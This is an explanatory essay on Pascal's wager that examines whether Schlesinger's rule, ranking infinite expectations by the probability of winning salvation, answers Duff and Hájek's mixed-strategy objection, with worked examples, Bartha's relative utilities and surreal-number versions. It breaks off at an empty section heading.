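# Can Schlesinger's tie-breaking principle answer the mixed-strategy objection to Pascal's wager?

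## What is the mixed-strategy objection to Pascal's wager?

Pascal's wager is an argument that a rational person should commit to God even if nobody can prove that God exists. It comes from the *Pensées*, the unfinished notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), published after his death. Pascal treats the question as a bet. Someone who wagers for God stakes a finite earthly life and may win an infinitely happy one, so even a small chance of winning seems worth the stake. Pascal knew that people cannot simply decide to believe, so wagering for God means taking up a way of life meant to foster belief in God and keeping it up until death.

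Proponents of the mixed-strategy objection accept all of Pascal's assumptions but deny that his conclusion follows. Most other critics dispute the assumptions, arguing for instance that there are many possible gods, or that infinite happiness may be more than a human being could have. If a chance of an infinite reward is worth infinitely much, then so is a chance of getting that chance. By Pascal's own reasoning, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is therefore worth exactly as much as wagering outright, and so is almost any other action. The philosopher Antony Duff raised the objection in 1986, and Alan Hájek gave it its best-known form in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

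### Pascal's bet in modern terms

Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility. A utility is a number representing how much a person values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so that person should take the bet.

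The wager has the same structure, with one unusual entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, an entry that Hájek also wrote, has this table, in which p is a person's probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The argument then has three premises:

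1. The table is correct.
2. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a positive probability.
3. Rationality requires a person to perform the act of maximum expected utility, when there is one.

Some readers think f₂ should be minus infinity, to represent hell. Hájek keeps it finite because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than God's mercy towards the elect.

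To calculate with ∞, one needs two rules. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by a positive number. Hájek calls ∞ "reflexive" under addition and under multiplication for this reason. The expected utilities are then:

- Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = some finite number

The result doesn't depend on the value of p. Someone who thinks God's existence as likely as not and someone who puts it at one in a trillion get the same answer, so the wager applies to both. The result also holds if God helps people to wager, which would make God's existence more likely given that someone wagers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out, the expected utility of wagering is still infinite in that case, and the expected utility of not wagering is still finite.

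### From a tie between two chances of heaven to a tie between all acts

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey noticed a problem with this arithmetic in 1983, in a passage that Hájek quotes. Suppose one act brings a .99 chance of heaven, another brings a .01 chance, and everything else at stake is finite. Jeffrey thought it clear that a person would and should strongly prefer the .99 chance. But any positive probability times ∞ is ∞, which is the same rule that made p irrelevant, so .99 × ∞ and .01 × ∞ are equal and the two acts tie in expected utility.

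Duff turned this into an argument against Pascal. Duff wrote that no course of action can make it certain that I will not come to believe in God. Whatever I do, there is some positive probability q that I will end up believing, so the expected utility of my action includes the term q × p × ∞, which is infinite. Duff remarked that this might look like a reductio ad absurdum of the wager, and suggested that the fault might lie in combining infinity with probability at all.

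Hájek begins with something more controlled. A person tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads and wagers against God if it lands tails. This is a mixed strategy: a chance device decides which of two acts the person performs. Its expected utility is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × [(p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃)]) = ∞.

Tossing the coin has the same infinite expected utility as wagering for God outright. Any other event with a positive probability could replace the coin toss. The person could wager for God only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins next week. With a million tickets in the lottery, the first term is 1/1,000,000 × ∞, which is still ∞. Hájek's most extreme example is a meteor that passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling and comes out on the other side.

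Hájek, following Duff, extends the objection to acts that involve no randomizing device. Someone who has a beer instead of thinking about the wager should still give some positive probability to wagering for God in the end, since people sometimes find religion unexpectedly. Having the beer therefore has infinite expected utility. So does worshipping the devil in a determined effort to avoid God, since the effort might fail. Hájek has since added that deliberating about the wager also has infinite expected utility, so a person might as well keep deliberating. Some philosophers deny that people can rationally assign probabilities to their own acts while they deliberate. Hájek and Jackson answer that the expected utility of deliberating would then be undefined. Wagering for God would still not have a higher expected utility, because nothing exceeds an undefined quantity.

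The claim about every act depends on whose probabilities are used, which is Hájek's one caveat to Duff. Someone might be certain of never wagering for God, and for that person the beer would have a finite expectation. To rule this out, Hájek appeals to regularity, the requirement that a rational person give probability 0 only to contradictions. Ending up religious is not a contradiction, so it must get a positive probability whatever one is doing. The usual motive for regularity is open-mindedness, since under the standard rules for learning from evidence, a person who gives something probability 0 can never come to take it seriously. Regularity also helps Pascal by providing a defence of his second premise, for which he gave no argument.

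Regularity is controversial. Hájek and Jackson mention a radium atom, which may decay at exactly noon although the standard theory gives that event probability 0. Real-valued probabilities cannot be positive for every one of uncountably many instants. Some authors try to save regularity with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, but an infinitesimal times ∞ need not be infinite, which puts the beer argument back in doubt. Hájek himself calls the appeal to regularity overkill. The beer argument needs only a person who gives some positive probability, for whatever reason, to eventually wagering for God, and most people who have met a convert probably do. Regularity matters only for the stronger claim that *every* rational person's acts all tie, and the coin toss does not depend on it.

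This seems to conflict with Pascal's table, which gives wagering against God a finite expected utility. Hájek and Jackson note that the objection doesn't refute the verdict that a person should not wager against God outright. But if Duff is right, nobody can perform that act with certainty. A person can only try, with some chance of failing. Much therefore depends on what a person's options really are, and Pascal's two rows may describe results that people can only make more or less likely.

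### What Hájek concludes

Hájek's main conclusion is that the wager is invalid. A person can accept all three premises and still deny that rationality requires wagering for God, because many other acts have the same maximum expected utility. The third premise applies only when a single act has the highest expected utility, and the coin example alone is enough to establish that no single act does.

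A second conclusion depends on the claim that everything a person might do has expected utility ∞. If that is true, all decisions are equally good and practical reasoning is useless. Practical reasoning is surely of some use, so Hájek treats this as a reductio of using infinite utilities of this simple kind in decision theory. He does not share Duff's suspicion of infinity in general, and he proposes versions of the wager that use other infinite numbers.

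One could object that Hájek has attacked the first premise. Pascal's table has two rows and Hájek has added more, so perhaps the table was wrong and the reasoning from it was fine. Hájek concedes part of this in an endnote. In his defence, decision theorists normally list only the pure acts in a table, but treat every mixture of them as available too, with its expected utility already fixed by the entries. There are uncountably many mixtures, so nobody could list them all. But he allows that Pascal's text may not settle which diagnosis is right, and that it may not matter much, because an argument with a false premise is as unsound as an invalid one. That seems correct. A defender of Pascal who says the table was wrong still has to explain why the coin toss is worse than outright wagering.

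Rejecting Pascal's premises may not avoid the problem either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek imagines someone who thinks the premises are almost certainly false but gives a tiny probability to all of them being true. That probability times ∞ is still ∞, so the sceptic's acts all tie in expected utility too. If the sceptic also gives some probability to an infinitely bad outcome, the expected utilities take the form ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the acts can't be compared. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

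### Tossing the coin again

Monton (2011) argued in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that Pascal's defenders do not need a principle for breaking the ties. A person might roll an n-sided die and resolve to believe in God only if it lands on 1. If it lands on another number, the person is now an unbeliever with no prospect of the reward and faces the same choice as before. If rolling was rational the first time, it still is, so the person should keep rolling until a 1 comes up. With a fixed die, the chance of missing k times in a row is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so with probability 1 the person ends up a believer after finitely many rolls. Monton says that someone who can foresee this may as well choose to believe straight away.

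Hájek had anticipated something like this in another endnote. After losing the toss, he wrote, "you still enjoy infinite expectation whatever you do next". Monton thinks this is a mistake. A lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. In the same way, a plan that had infinite expected utility before the roll may not have it afterwards.

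Monton is right about the ticket, but the example doesn't fully answer Hájek's point. Hájek's sentence concerns whatever the person does next, and it rests on the claim that every act leaves some chance of wagering for God. On that view, the loser who goes for a beer already holds another ticket. Hájek's own calculation for the coin does give the tails branch a finite value, as Pascal's table does. Anyone who considers only that calculation should side with Monton, because wagering against God after tails is the worst option available. So the disagreement is about whether the objection covers every act or only coins and dice. Monton more or less grants this at the end of the paper, where he writes that his argument gives no reason to try to believe to people who have some chance of coming to believe without trying.

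Even for coins and dice, Monton needs more than expected utility. At each moment, rolling again has the same expected utility as believing outright, so a person who maximizes expected utility may always roll once more. If rolls take time, this can go on for a whole life. Someone who rolls a million-sided die once a day for fifty years has a chance of a little under 2 percent of ever getting a 1, even though their expected utility is infinite on every one of those days. Monton answers that the rolls could in principle come arbitrarily fast, since any interval of time contains infinitely many instants, and that where they cannot, a rational person should embrace the result that the rolls would eventually produce.

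Robertson replied in 2012 that some sequences of rolls bring no such result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the exchange, Robertson's unbeliever changes the die each time, rolling one with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16, and in general one with (n + 1)² sides on the nth roll. Every roll has a positive chance of success, so every roll has infinite expected utility. The chance of missing every time is

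¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …

The product is 2/3 after two rolls, 5/8 after three, and (n + 2)/(2n + 2) after n, which falls towards ½ as n grows. A person who follows this plan for ever has only a ½ chance of ever wagering for God.

Easwaran and Monton answered in the same year. If time is continuous, a person could get through Robertson's whole infinite sequence in a moment and would then have to decide what to do next. By Monton's reasoning, that person should roll again. Easwaran and Monton proved that a person who has a positive chance of wagering for God at each of uncountably many times will, with probability 1, do so at one of them, and they assume that nobody who has wagered turns back. When the trials are independent, the proof is short. Any positive chance is at least 1/m for some whole number m. There are only countably many whole numbers, so with uncountably many trials, infinitely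 many must have a chance of at least 1/m for the same m. The probability of failing at all of those is zero. Robertson's dice avoid this only because their chances shrink so quickly that only finitely many reach any given 1/m.

Easwaran and Monton concede that nobody could physically make uncountably many rolls, but they claim that a person should do what an idealized version of themselves, who could make the rolls, would end up doing.

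This reply requires much more than the objection, which needs only a single coin and Pascal's own arithmetic. First, the reply requires infinitely many acts in a finite time, and philosophers dispute whether that is even coherent. Second, it needs a reason why someone who will make only finitely many rolls should copy someone who makes uncountably many. Third, it assumes that the choice always comes up again. If a person could irrevocably hand over the decision, there would be no second roll, and adopting Robertson's whole series of dice in this way would amount to tossing a fair coin once. The third point is perhaps the weakest, since it is hard to see how anyone could give up the power to turn to religion later.

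Monton raises a more damaging case against his own argument. A person decides to remain an unbeliever for fifty years and then wager for God. There is some chance of living that long, so the plan has infinite expected utility, and because it involves no die, there is no losing roll after which the person must choose again. More recently, Neiva finds in *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* that the mixed-strategy objection holds even for people whose probability for God's existence is a range of values instead of a single number, provided that the range excludes zero. Rolling again helps Pascal, if at all, only with people who can believe at will and have no chance of coming to believe in any other way. To persuade anyone else, a defender of the wager needs a reason to rank one infinite expectation above another. In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed ranking them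 by the probability of winning the prize.

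## What does Schlesinger's rule say, and does it restore Pascal's conclusion?

Schlesinger stated the rule in two ways in "A Central Theistic Argument", a chapter in the 1994 collection *Gambling on God*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the version on page 90, where he wrote that among bets of infinite expected utility, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". Hájek quotes the version on page 97: "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". The prize is salvation, so Hájek takes the rule to require whatever act gives a person the greatest probability of salvation.

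### Rival gods and coin tosses

Schlesinger first used the rule on another problem, the many-gods objection. Pascal's table has a single column for God, presumably the Catholic God. Diderot pointed out in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. If several gods each offer infinite happiness to their own followers, betting on any one of them has infinite expected utility, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer Pascal's. Schlesinger answered that one should bet on the most probable god.

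This works only if some gods are more probable than others, and possible gods are easy to invent. James Cargile imagined, for every real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. In 1989 William Lycan and Schlesinger borrowed scientists' practice of preferring the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Lycan and Schlesinger thought the simplest god is an absolutely perfect one, because perfection implies all the other traits tradition ascribes to God. Armour-Garb, in *Betting on God* (1999), and Saka, in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001), argue that the appeal to simplicity fails. Their criticism concerns where the probabilities come from, so someone could accept it and still use the rule.

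Which bet is best under Schlesinger's rule depends on which gods a person takes seriously. Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018), describes a case with two gods. A perverse god rewards only people who wager on no god, and a nice god rewards both those people and its own followers. Suppose the perverse god has probability p and the nice god has probability q. A follower of the nice god then has a chance q of the reward and an atheist has a chance p + q, so atheism is the better bet under the rule.

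The two wordings give different results for coins and dice. A person who tosses a coin and a person who wagers outright both bet on the same outcome, that Pascal's God exists, and the coin does not change its probability. The page-90 wording, read literally, leaves them tied. The page-97 wording breaks the tie, because tossing the coin makes the person less likely ever to win the prize.

The wordings can also give different results when the choice is between gods. Suppose one god has probability 0.01 but is so demanding that only 10 percent of would-be followers succeed, while a rival has probability 0.008 and 90 percent succeed. The first god is more probable, but the chance of winning the prize is higher with the rival (0.0072, compared with 0.001). Answering the mixed-strategy objection requires the page-97 wording.

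Joshua Golding proposed a similar principle in the same year. Golding wrote that when an infinite value is at stake, the rational choice is the option most likely to attain it, "regardless of what other probabilities or finite values are at stake". Schlesinger's wording on page 90 covers only options with infinite expectations, whereas Golding's principle applies whether or not the expectations tie.

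In *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), Askell answered the mixed-strategy objection with what she called a "probability dominance" argument. It applies to people who already think that wagering now is more likely to lead to heaven than rolling a die or drinking a beer, and it concludes that they should wager now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principle in her later chapter, "Prudential Objections to Atheism" (2019), as similar to Schlesinger's.

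### A worked example

Suppose someone gives God's existence a probability of 0.01, and that God saves exactly those who end up as believers. Outright wagering gives this person a 0.8 chance of ending up a believer, since religious practice does not always produce belief. Ignoring the matter gives a 0.02 chance, because people sometimes convert unexpectedly. A fair coin toss between the two gives a chance of (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.41.

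| Option | Chance of ending up a believer | Chance of salvation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | 0.8 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin | 0.41 | 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.0041 | ∞ |
| Ignore the matter | 0.02 | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | ∞ |

Pascal's premises leave the three options tied. By Schlesinger's rule the person should wager outright, because 0.008 is the largest chance of salvation.

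The same holds for any other chance device. Let p be the person's credence in God, w the chance of ending up a believer by wagering outright, and n the chance by ignoring the matter. Someone who wagers with probability q, and otherwise ignores the matter, has this chance of salvation:

p × [qw + (1 − q)n] = p × [n + q(w − n)]

If w is greater than n, this increases with q and is largest when q is 1, which is outright wagering. The credence p multiplies every option equally, so it cannot change their order. Someone who puts the probability of God's existence at one in a trillion gets the same ranking as someone who puts it at 0.01. The rule therefore breaks the tie without making the conclusion depend on the exact probability of God's existence, and that independence is what made Pascal's argument so powerful.

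The rule also handles a case Monton raised against his own argument, in which a person plans to remain an unbeliever for fifty years and then wager. If the person has a 0.7 chance of living that long, and a 0.02 chance of having converted if they die sooner, the plan gives them about a 0.57 chance of belief. Their chance of salvation is then about 0.0057, less than 0.008.

This depends on w being greater than n, which neither Pascal's premises nor the rule guarantees. William James observed that God might not reward people who strive to believe for mercenary reasons. If so, a person who wagers because of Pascal's argument might have no chance of salvation, while a person who ignores the argument and later converts for a better reason would still have some. The rule would then favour ignoring Pascal's argument.

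### Hájek's verdict in 2003

Hájek called the rule prima facie plausible, while noting that Roy Sorensen disagreed, and he granted that it excludes the coin, the die and every other mixed strategy. He even thought that Pascal might have done well to adopt it. But Pascal never appeals to it, so Hájek maintains that the wager as it stands is still invalid, though he says similar arguments may be valid.

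As a judgement about Pascal's text, this is hard to dispute. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether to wager, because that person can add the missing premises to Pascal's three:

4. When several options tie at infinite expected utility, rationality requires the one with the greatest probability of winning the infinite prize.
5. Outright wagering has a greater probability of winning that prize than any other option.

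Adding Schlesinger's principle makes the argument valid. Philosophers often supply unstated premises for old arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one might regard the principle as a friendly addition to the wager.

However, the new premises need a defence. Pascal's third premise was ordinary decision theory, which people accept for reasons unrelated to religion. Premise 4 goes beyond that theory. Premise 5 combines a psychological claim about how people come to believe with a theological claim about whom God saves. The repaired argument requires wagering to be the most likely way to succeed, whereas the original required only that it have some chance of success.

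### What a person can actually choose

Premise 5 is hard to assess without knowing what the other options are, which Hájek and Jackson raise as a difficulty for the rule. If a person can simply wager for God, then doing so clearly maximizes the probability. If people can only make wagering more or less likely, Hájek and Jackson ask whether the best option is trying to wager, intending to wager, or something else, none of which was in Pascal's table.

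Believing in God cannot be one of the options, since nobody can choose to believe on the spot. Pascal's own advice was to behave like a believer, for example by taking holy water and having masses said. But Oppy doubts whether, on Pascal's theology, anything less than belief would bring salvation, so there may be no act a person can choose that has infinite utility if God exists. A follower of Pascal might reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that God would fully reward genuine striving even if belief never came.

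In the example, outright wagering gives a 0.008 chance of salvation because the person's credence in God is 0.01 and the effort to believe fails one time in five. If God rewards the effort itself, the chance rises to 0.01. Either way, outright wagering gives a better chance of salvation than the coin toss.

Hájek and Jackson leave their question open, but the rule seems to lead to a more demanding conclusion than Pascal's. "Wagering for God" covers many ways of life, from attending weekly mass to living in a monastery, and some are probably better than others at producing lasting belief. Under the rule, a person should choose the most effective one, so a merely sincere attempt is not enough. But there may be no most effective one. If a little more devotion always raised the chance slightly, nobody could follow Golding's principle, which requires the highest probability, though Schlesinger's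 advice to "try and increase" the probability would still make sense.

### Credences that are ranges

Neiva argues that the rule fails for people whose credence in God is imprecise. An agnostic may have too little evidence to settle on a number like 0.01, and may be able to say only that the probability lies between 0.001 and 0.1. Neiva sees no principled reason to use the top, the bottom or the midpoint of that range to break the tie, and thinks that without such a reason nobody can compare outright wagering with a mixed strategy. The problem gets worse if the mixed strategy's own chances are imprecise.

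The first part of this argument seems too quick, because a person doesn't need to choose a credence if every credence in the range ranks the options the same way. With the chances of belief from the example, outright wagering has a chance of salvation between 0.0008 and 0.08, and the coin toss has one between 0.00041 and 0.041. The options can be compared even though these ranges overlap, because the same credence multiplies both chances of belief. Outright wagering is therefore almost twice as likely to lead to salvation at every credence in the range.

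Neiva uses this kind of unanimity elsewhere in the paper to show that outright wagering beats mixed strategies when the utility of salvation shrinks if multiplied by a probability. The coin toss would be permissible only under a weaker standard, which allows any option whose highest value is at least as great as each rival's lowest value. Neiva acknowledges that this standard may be too permissive to take seriously.

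Neiva considers only one God, but imprecise credences are a bigger problem for the rule's original use, which was choosing between rival gods. Suppose that someone's credence in one god ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, and their credence in a rival ranges from 0.02 to 0.04. The first god is more probable on some values in those ranges and the rival is more probable on others, so the rule doesn't settle which to choose. It can also fail to settle the choice with a single God, if the person is so unsure about religious practice that the ranges leave open whether it makes belief more likely at all.

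### Deliberators with no credence about their own choice

Some people may lack even an imprecise probability for what they will do. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and others hold that a rational person must have no such probability while still deliberating. Hájek rejects this view in a 2024 paper that he and Jackson summarize, and argues that it would not rescue the wager even if it were correct.

Hájek argues that deliberating would have an undefined expected utility, and a similar argument applies to Schlesinger's rule. If the probability that deliberators will wager for God is undefined, then so is their probability of winning salvation by continuing to deliberate, and it cannot be compared with the 0.008 for outright wagering.

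This gap affects only the comparison with putting off the decision. The rule requires only the probability of ending up a believer given each option, and a person can judge that tossing the coin would give a 0.41 chance of belief without having any credence about whether they will toss it. The ranking in the example therefore still holds.

### Better heavens, infinite losses and infinite games

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (2019), imagine two heavens. One repeats a moderately happy moment forever, such as enjoying a decent meal, and the other repeats a moment of great joy, such as a wedding day. Both contain infinite total happiness, but a person should prefer the joyful one. In a second case, the two heavens are equally good, but the chance of reaching one is 0.000001 and the chance of reaching the other is 0.999999. A person should clearly prefer the better chance.

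Jackson and Rogers use these cases to argue that people can rationally rank infinite goods, not to criticise Schlesinger. The second case supports his rule, but the first is a counterexample because the rule considers only probability. If the joyful heaven is worth 2 units of utility per day and the moderate one 1, a 0.39 chance of the joyful heaven is worth 0.78 units per day on average, while a 0.4 chance of the moderate one is worth 0.4. The rule favours the moderate heaven anyway, because it is slightly more probable.

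Pascal could reply that salvation is the best thing possible, so there is no better heaven to win. That is a good reply for coins and dice, since the prize is the same whichever option a person takes. It doesn't help Schlesinger with rival gods who offer different heavens.

Infinite losses cause a different problem. Jackson and Rogers give a table in which Christianity and Islam each bring infinite happiness to their own believers and infinite misery to believers in the other religion. The expected utility of joining either religion is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Schlesinger's wording on page 90 does not apply because it covers only infinite expectations.

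Applying the rule anyway gives bad results, because it ignores the probability of hell. It would rank an act with a 0.5 chance of heaven and a 0.5 chance of hell above an act with a 0.49 chance of heaven and no chance of hell. This causes no problem when Pascal's God is the only god considered. If that God sends every unbeliever to hell, the chances of hell in the example are 0.002 for outright wagering, 0.0059 for the coin toss and 0.0098 for ignoring the matter. The option with the best chance of heaven therefore also has the smallest chance of hell. With rival gods, the option with the best chance of heaven may have a greater chance of hell than another option.

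An option can also have an infinite expectation without offering any infinite prize. In the St Petersburg game, a person tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of the first heads coming on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the payoff is 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. Hájek and Jackson note that most people would not pay more than $20 to play.

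A second game might pay $1,000 more than this one however the coin lands. It would be plainly better, but both games have infinite expectations and neither has any chance of an infinite prize, so Schlesinger's rule leaves them tied. That is a defect in a general principle for infinite expectations, but it does not affect the choice between wagering and tossing a coin.

The rule does rank even a tiny chance of salvation above a guaranteed St Petersburg game, because every payoff in the game is finite. Hájek remarks that Pascal could stipulate this ranking, in a version of the wager where any increase in the chance of salvation outweighs every earthly good.

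## Can the rule be justified, or is it ad hoc?

Roy Sorensen objected in 1994 that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Pascal's wager, Hájek suggests that this may mean the rule lacks the foundations that expected utility has. Expected utility is supported by a theorem that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has a reason to maximize expected utility even in cases they have never thought about. Schlesinger's rule had no such support, and one might suspect that he adopted it only because the wager needed it.

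### When a better chance is enough

The simplest defence of the rule appeals to intuition. Jackson and Rogers describe a choice between a 0.000001 and a 0.999999 chance of the same heaven, where the loser is annihilated either way. The options differ only in the probability of heaven, and hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

Dominance reasoning supports the intuition. Suppose that, in a draw from a million tickets, the worse option wins heaven only on ticket 1 and the better option wins it on tickets 1 to 999,999. The better option does at least as well on every ticket and better on all but two. This argument involves no arithmetic with ∞, so it can't produce a tie.

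If all else were equal, dominance would also rank the three options from the earlier example, where outright wagering gives a 0.008 chance of salvation, the coin toss 0.0041 and ignoring the matter 0.0002. But wagering may reduce earthly utility by a finite amount. Suppose that, without salvation, a secular life is worth 100 and a religious one 90. Someone who ignores the matter is certain to get at least 100, while someone who wagers outright has only a 0.008 chance of doing so. Neither option dominates the other. To recommend wagering, one has to claim that an extra 0.0078 chance of salvation is worth more than 10 units of earthly utility. Schlesinger's rule implies this claim, but dominance does not support it.

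Jackson and Rogers have a method that does account for what a person gives up by wagering. They assume that heaven provides a finite amount of happiness each day, compare the options over longer and longer periods, and look at the ratio their values approach. Say heaven is worth 1 unit a day and a religious life reduces happiness by 10,000 units in total. After T days, outright wagering is worth 0.008T − 10,000, the coin toss 0.0041T − 5,000, and ignoring the matter 0.0002T. Ignoring the matter is the best of the three for roughly the first 3,500 years. After that, outright wagering remains the best, and the ratio of its value to that of the coin toss approaches 80 to 41.

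The method gives the same result as Schlesinger's rule here, but not in every case. In Jackson and Rogers's main example, Peter divides his credence among eight worldviews. He gives 0.2 to universalism, on which everyone goes to heaven, and 0.03 each to Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism. Joining any of those three religions gives him a 0.23 chance of eternal happiness, the highest available, so Schlesinger's rule leaves them tied. The method favours Islam because, in the example, its hell is twice as painful as theirs. Jackson and Rogers present the method as just one illustration of how to compare infinite goods. They do not derive it from axioms, so it doesn't fully answer Sorensen.

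### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, set out to supply the missing foundations. He starts from the standard axioms behind expected utility:

1. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings are consistent with one another.
2. Replacing a prize with a better one, at the same probability, improves a gamble (better prizes).
3. Of two gambles on the same two prizes, the one more likely to give the better prize is better (better chances).
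4. If the prizes of a gamble are themselves gambles, only the overall probabilities matter.
5. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

For a single prize, Schlesinger's rule is the better-chances axiom. A person who gives salvation infinite utility and is indifferent between options with equal expected utility violates the better-prizes, better-chances and continuity axioms. Bartha keeps the first four axioms and drops only continuity.

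Pascal's wager already violates continuity, because someone who prefers every positive chance of salvation to a dollar will never find a chance worth exactly a dollar. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires continuity, and Hájek has argued that it does not. But a critic who insists on continuity is objecting to Pascal's first premise, and can make that objection without the coin toss.

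Bartha also proves that better chances follows from the other axioms he keeps. In the example, a 0.0041 chance of salvation is the same as a 0.008 chance of a second gamble that gives salvation with probability 0.5125 and an ordinary earthly life otherwise. Salvation for certain is better than that second gamble. By the better-prizes axiom, a 0.008 chance of salvation is then better than a 0.008 chance of the second gamble, and so better than a 0.0041 chance of salvation. This is a good answer to Sorensen, at least where all else is equal, because anyone who rejects the rule there has to reject an axiom that has nothing to do with religion.

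To deal with finite costs, Bartha replaces utilities with ratios. In ordinary cases, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either, is

(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

If Z is worth 0, A 20 and B 100, the ratio is 0.2. This means the person is indifferent between A for certain and a 0.2 chance of B with Z otherwise. Because this second description uses only preferences, it still makes sense when B is salvation, whose utility no ordinary number can represent. For a person who prefers every positive chance of salvation to any earthly life, every earthly life has a relative utility of 0 and salvation has a relative utility of 1. Outright wagering then has an expected relative utility of (0.008 × 1) + (0.992 × 0) = 0.008, and the other two options have 0.0041 and 0.0002. Maximizing expected relative utility gives the same ranking as Schlesinger's rule,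 and Bartha calls Schlesinger's response "essentially correct".

On this scale the lives worth 90 and 100 both count as 0, so what one gives up by wagering no longer matters. Howard Sobel had objected that a similar proposal erases all differences between worldly goods. Bartha answers that the differences reappear when one measures relative to an earthly outcome instead.

Relative utilities also fix a defect in the rule. Earlier, a 0.39 chance of a joyful heaven seemed better than a 0.4 chance of a heaven half as good, although Schlesinger's rule favours the second. If the lesser heaven has a relative utility of ½, the two options come to 0.39 and 0.2, so the first correctly ranks higher. Bartha is drawn to an optional principle, the Parallax Postulate, which gives any two heavens a relative utility of 1 if both are infinitely better than earthly life. The idea is that nobody should risk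 losing one heaven for a better one when the alternative is an earthly life. But the postulate would make the 0.4 chance rank higher again, so a defender of Schlesinger would do better without it.

Bartha explicitly starts from the preference for salvation as infinitely better than anything on earth, and says his argument has no force for people who lack it. His axioms therefore don't show that anyone should value salvation infinitely, which Pascal's first premise already assumed. The theory does justify the step from that preference to "take the best available chance of salvation", and Sorensen's charge was about that step.

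### Numbers that do not tie

In 2003, Hájek instead replaced ∞ with quantities that make a tie-breaker unnecessary. One version uses the surreal numbers, which John Conway constructed in the 1970s. Each surreal number lies between two sets of numbers constructed earlier. For ω, the lower set contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the upper set is empty, so ω is larger than every whole number. Unlike ∞, ω obeys ordinary arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger.

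If salvation is worth ω, outright wagering is worth about 0.008ω, the coin toss about 0.0041ω and ignoring the matter about 0.0002ω. The finite terms don't change this order, because even 0.0001ω is larger than any finite amount. A person can therefore choose by maximizing expected utility alone.

Bartha objected that Hájek had not shown why a rational person should maximize expectations of this kind. Chen and Rubio supplied a reason in 2020 by proving a theorem for surreal utilities, similar to the theorem that underlies ordinary expected utility. Hájek and Jackson report that Chen and Rubio's theory respects dominance and ranks outright wagering above every mixed strategy.

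Hájek's second version gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value. Salvation has a heavenly value of 1 and everything else has 0, so an option's expected heavenly value is its probability of salvation. The ranking is lexical, meaning that a person compares expected heavenly values first and considers earthly values only if those are exactly equal. This reproduces Schlesinger's rule and adds a second criterion. If two religious orders offer the same 0.008 chance of salvation, the person should join the one with better food.

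Building the rule into the utilities seems less ad hoc than stating it separately, because Hausner and Thrall had worked out the theory of lexical utilities in 1954, forty years before Schlesinger's chapter.

The surreal and lexical versions differ on whether someone with an infinitesimal credence in God should wager. Hájek explains how a person might come to have such a credence: there are infinitely many possible gods, and someone with no reason to favour any of them might spread their credence evenly. If their credence in Pascal's God is 1/ω, outright wagering gives them a 0.8/ω chance of salvation. On the surreal version, salvation is worth ω, so that chance is worth only 0.8 units. Ignoring the matter is worth 0.02 units, so if a religious life means an earthly loss of 10 units, the person should not wager. On the lexical version they should still wager, because 0.8/ω is greater than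 0.02/ω and no earthly loss counts against it.

The surreal result depends on how small the credence is. At a credence of 1/√ω, which is also infinitesimal but much larger than 1/ω, the expected benefit is 0.8√ω, which is infinite, so wagering is again the better choice. Chen and Rubio accept that surreal utilities cannot show that everyone with a positive credence should wager. Pascal seems to have excluded the problem cases by assuming "a finite number of chances of loss", though Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, finds Pascal's reasons for rejecting infinitesimal probabilities unclear.

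### Hájek's dilemma

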